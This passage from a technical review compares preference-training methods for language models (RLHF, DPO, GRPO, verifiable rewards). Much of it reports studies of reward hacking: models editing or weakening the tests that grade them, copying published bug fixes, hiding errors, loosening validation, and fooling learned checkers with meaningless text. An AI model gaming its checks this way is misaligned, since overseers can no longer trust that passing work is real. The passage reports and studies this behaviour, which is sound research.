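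In RLHF, the reward model would learn the rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning would search for a policy that scores well under it. RLHF and DPO get the same information from the comparisons, but RLHF uses it better because it considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward. DPO considers a wider set of policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to complicated rewards.

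A bound from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the benefit of a smaller set. Suppose that a learner chooses among N candidate preference models, one of which is correct, by finding the best fit to n comparisons. With 95% probability, its average squared error, on a measure of distance between probabilities, is at most

2 · log(N / 0.05) / n.

With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is about 0.020 for 1,000 candidates and 0.034 for a million. The larger set needs about 1.7 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Real networks don't choose from a finite list, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect.

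To test their explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. They report evidence against explanations based only on better regularisation, the computational benefits of fresh samples, or reward models' ability to learn from a wider range of data. They found the most support for the explanation based on the difference between judging and generating, but acknowledge that the other factors are hard to rule out.

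Swamy and colleagues argue that a simpler rule can be easier to learn even if the reward model and the policy could express the same functions. This is their answer to the objection that a reward model is usually as large and complex as the policy, so nothing forces it to learn a simple rule. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some support. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same 1.4-billion-parameter network on randomly assigned labels. Over three passes, the DPO policy memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model did no better than guessing. But the reward model might memorise them under other training settings, and InstructGPT's reward models did overfit.

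Ivison and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for the explanation. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better than a 13-billion-parameter one at choosing among sampled responses, but using it for PPO raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. The gain was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58% accuracy. Judging is plausibly easier than generating on such problems. But if accurate judgement were the main benefit of a reward model, the larger model should have helped more on the other benchmarks too.

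The explanation also leaves out evidence that a good judge helps most if it keeps assessing what the policy writes. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, offline DPO had labels from an almost perfect judge but did clearly worse than online DPO. Those labels covered only the starting model's responses, so the policy received no feedback on the new mistakes it made later.

Restricting the search to policies that suit a simple reward reduces overfitting, but a simple reward can be wrong. For example, it can treat longer answers as better, and the restriction can make this kind of reward hacking more likely.

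### Methods in current use

Research papers from 2025 describe a mixture of methods rather than a return to PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues call DPO and GRPO the standard methods for this stage of training. They say DPO is popular for open-ended tasks because it is simple, and GRPO is widely used because it has succeeded with models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best known of these models, was trained with GRPO both on problems with checkable answers and on other tasks. Swamy and colleagues observe that developers of the most capable models usually train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning.

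Developers also choose methods because they are faster or need less compute, so a method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. DPO needs only two responses per prompt for each training step, while GRPO trains on a whole group. Semi-online DPO can also generate responses for many updates in parallel, because it doesn't have to wait for new weights after each one. The time saved matters most for large models and long tasks, where generating responses takes much of the training time.

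## Replacing the reward model with automatic checks

A developer can also keep reinforcement learning but replace the learned reward model with a program that scores each response. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known correct answer, and for code it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*.

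When automatic checks replace the reward model, the policy still samples responses and learns through PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm. Any hacking or collapse that remains can't come from a learned reward model. DPO removes both the sampling and the reward model, so it can't show which of the two caused a problem.

### Which errors a program removes

A learned reward model can overrate long answers, overfit its training comparisons and misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on. A program that checks only the final answer avoids these faults because it ignores the rest of the response and applies the same rules every time. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used mathematics checkers on a strong model's answers and found that more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct.

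The checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. A policy can't gain undeserved reward from these errors, but they cause training to discourage some correct answers. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

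Huang and colleagues tried to recover these answers by using a small language model to recheck any answer the rules rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the small model, which improved its judgments on a fixed set of answers. But the policy learned to exploit it during training, and the best version of the policy from that run scored only 55.6%. In further tests, even meaningless text could fool checkers that wrote out their reasoning. Checkers that returned only a verdict were much more robust.

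This is good evidence that a learned judge can add a weakness that fixed rules don't have, since the policy and the training problems stayed the same. But matching a final answer leaves very little room for cheating, while code tests leave more, particularly if the model can change the files around them.

### Hacking a test instead of a reward model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which researchers can count hacks exactly. The model must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original problem, which the researchers check separately. Training uses the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward. A response is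 a hack if it earns the proxy reward without the true one, either by weakening the test or by changing the problem.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with GRPO and no other preparation. Six got better at solving the problems. The other two learned to hack the reward, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up doing so about 60% of the time.

Fine-tuning the models on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning made hacking much more common. The stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, so the successful hacks stayed in. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

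The fine-tuned models hardly hacked at first, but several began within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack only with the fine-tuning. It then hacked 96% of the time when it always chose the most likely token and 85% with ordinary sampling, and its true reward fell as it hacked more. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same training, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

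In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three of the smaller models they tested started hacking later with 5% than with the higher shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking with 5% and at around half with 10% or 20%, although it had reached 60% without any fine-tuning. The honest examples probably taught it to solve more of the problems, so it had less to gain from hacking.

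The hacking also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these solutions judged to be hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The models tailored their answers to the visible tests, a different hack from the one they had learned in the arithmetic task. The judge agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

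In Countdown-Code, the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell, even though there was no learned reward model. However, the setting makes cheating unusually easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which also lets a model edit its own tests, cautions that developers don't typically configure production systems this way, since they can deny the model access to the tests.

### Penalties and cleaner data

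Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to hacking.

| Remedy | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Lower reward for hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Hacks removed from the fine-tuning data | Near zero | About 0.78 |

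Removing the hacks before fine-tuning worked best. It requires an accurate check of every example, but only once and before reinforcement learning starts.

The penalty reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and larger penalties worked better. This is partly because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose four attempts at a problem include one honest solution, two hacks and one failure. If a hack earns 0.75, the group's average is 0.625, so training still makes hacks more likely. If a hack earns 0.25, the average is 0.375, so training makes them less likely. But on a problem that the model never solves honestly, a hack still earns more than a failure at any of these penalties.

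Larger penalties also reduced hacking on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. But the penalty depends on detecting hacks during training. This is easy in Countdown-Code because every hack changes something in the files that the model should have left alone, so a simple comparison reveals it. The same comparison would miss many real hacks, which don't make such changes.

### Hacking in a developer's own runs

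*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two models with 310 billion and about a trillion parameters, describes hacking of test-based rewards during training. Many of the training tasks ask the model to repair a bug in public software. Someone has usually already published a fix, and in early experiments models looked for it instead of working out their own. The tests still passed, so the models earned the full reward.

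Xiaomi's developers removed traces of the solutions from the training environments and restricted network access. They then had another model search for remaining ways to cheat. The model found many that they had not seen in training, and they repeated the cleaning and searching until it found no more. During the final runs, a grading model examined groups of attempts at many of the coding tasks, and confirmed hacks received no reward. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout these runs.

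That rate is low, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would still be around 500 attempts. The figure also counts only the hacks that Xiaomi detected. The grader is itself a learned model, so Xiaomi still relied on one to protect a reward that came from tests.

The grader also dealt with subtler behaviour than copying a fix. Policies trained without it increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added speculative code that might help a test pass. Such code can pass every test and still be worse for its maintainers, much as padding can raise a reward model's score without improving the answer.

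Other developers report similar problems. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), new hacks appeared late in training even after the developers had removed the known leaks. They then blocked certain network requests, and manual inspection suggested that this effectively eliminated the hacking. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models copying existing solutions in early runs. These developers' accounts of their own systems were not independently audited, but they show that the problem isn't confined to small artificial tasks.

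### Collapse under rule-based rewards

PPO can collapse when a program supplies the reward, and a badly trained value network is one cause. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that methods without a value network can collapse too. They trained QwenVL2.5-7B, which reads images and text, on about 15,600 mathematics problems with known answers. They used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the required format.

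They left out the KL penalty towards the reference policy because several earlier studies had suggested that it limits improvement. Without it, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all collapsed partway through training. REINFORCE++ combines REINFORCE with PPO's clip and normalises advantages across the whole batch. RLOO also used the clip in this experiment.

Liu and colleagues blame the one-sided clip, which doesn't limit the gradient for a token with a negative advantage and a probability ratio above 1. The table shows how strongly different losses push down the probability of such a token when its advantage is −1.

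| Probability ratio | PPO's clip | With an extra cap at 3 | CPGD, without its drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Under PPO's clip, a large gradient on one token can drive other tokens' ratios to extremes, which makes the next update on the same batch even less reliable. Capping the ratio at 3 kept GRPO stable, but training then no longer corrects the bad tokens whose probability has risen most. CPGD (clipped policy gradient optimisation with policy drift) uses the logarithm of the ratio instead, so the gradient doesn't grow with the ratio.

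A *drift penalty* also kept GRPO stable. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the version that generated the current batch, rather than from the reference policy. In CPGD's form, the penalty pushes each token's ratio back towards 1, with a strength proportional to the ratio's distance from 1, up to a limit. It lowers the probability of a token whose ratio is 1.5 and raises that of a token whose ratio is 0.5, regardless of their advantages. The clip can't push a ratio back towards 1.

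CPGD doesn't need the drift penalty to be stable, however. Without it, training was still stable and the overall score was the same, 1.11 times the starting model's. The clip mattered more, because when Liu and colleagues removed it, training stayed stable but responses shrank to trivial text that earned the format reward without any reasoning. The models still did well on multiple-choice questions like those in training, but on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, their scores fell from the starting model's 20.2% to 8% or less. So even a simple format rule could be hacked, and whether the policy did so depended on how the optimiser limited its updates.

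These experiments used one model and one training dataset, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping or a small learning rate can partly prevent the collapse. No one seems to have independently replicated the results. *COSMO-RL* (2025) adopts CPGD and repeats the claim that it is more stable than GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, but does not separately test why those methods collapsed.

Other work supports parts of the diagnosis. Xiaomi limited the ratios from above and below for both positive and negative advantages, which closes the gap in PPO's clip. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) also found that GRPO first improved and then deteriorated on tasks in a computer terminal, but suggests a different cause: GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) questions whether the mismatch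 between old and current policies is the central problem, and points instead to how updating one token shifts probability to others. Researchers therefore agree that these runs can collapse without a learned reward model, but disagree about the main reason.

Xiaomi traced another kind of instability to the design of its models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small *router* that sends each token to a few of them. When training updated the router, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and the share of nearly idle experts grew from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring only the router's original values brought the loads almost back to normal and left benchmark scores unchanged. This is strong evidence that changes in the router caused the imbalance, and Xiaomi froze the router for the final runs.

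### Tasks that no program can check

A program can be a poor proxy even if nobody tampers with it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists shortcuts practitioners take when building checks, such as looking only at the outcome, tolerating errors in how the program extracts an answer, or applying outdated rules. Developers can inspect a program more easily than a reward model's weights, and can correct it more easily once they notice a mistake.

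Many tasks have no suitable automatic check. About 13% of Xiaomi's training tasks concerned visual design, where good solutions vary too much for fixed rules to capture their quality, so learned judges compared the results. Much of what RLHF teaches is also hard to capture in fixed rules. For example, a program can't test whether a reply to a distressed user is kind, so developers still need human judgements or a model that imitates them.
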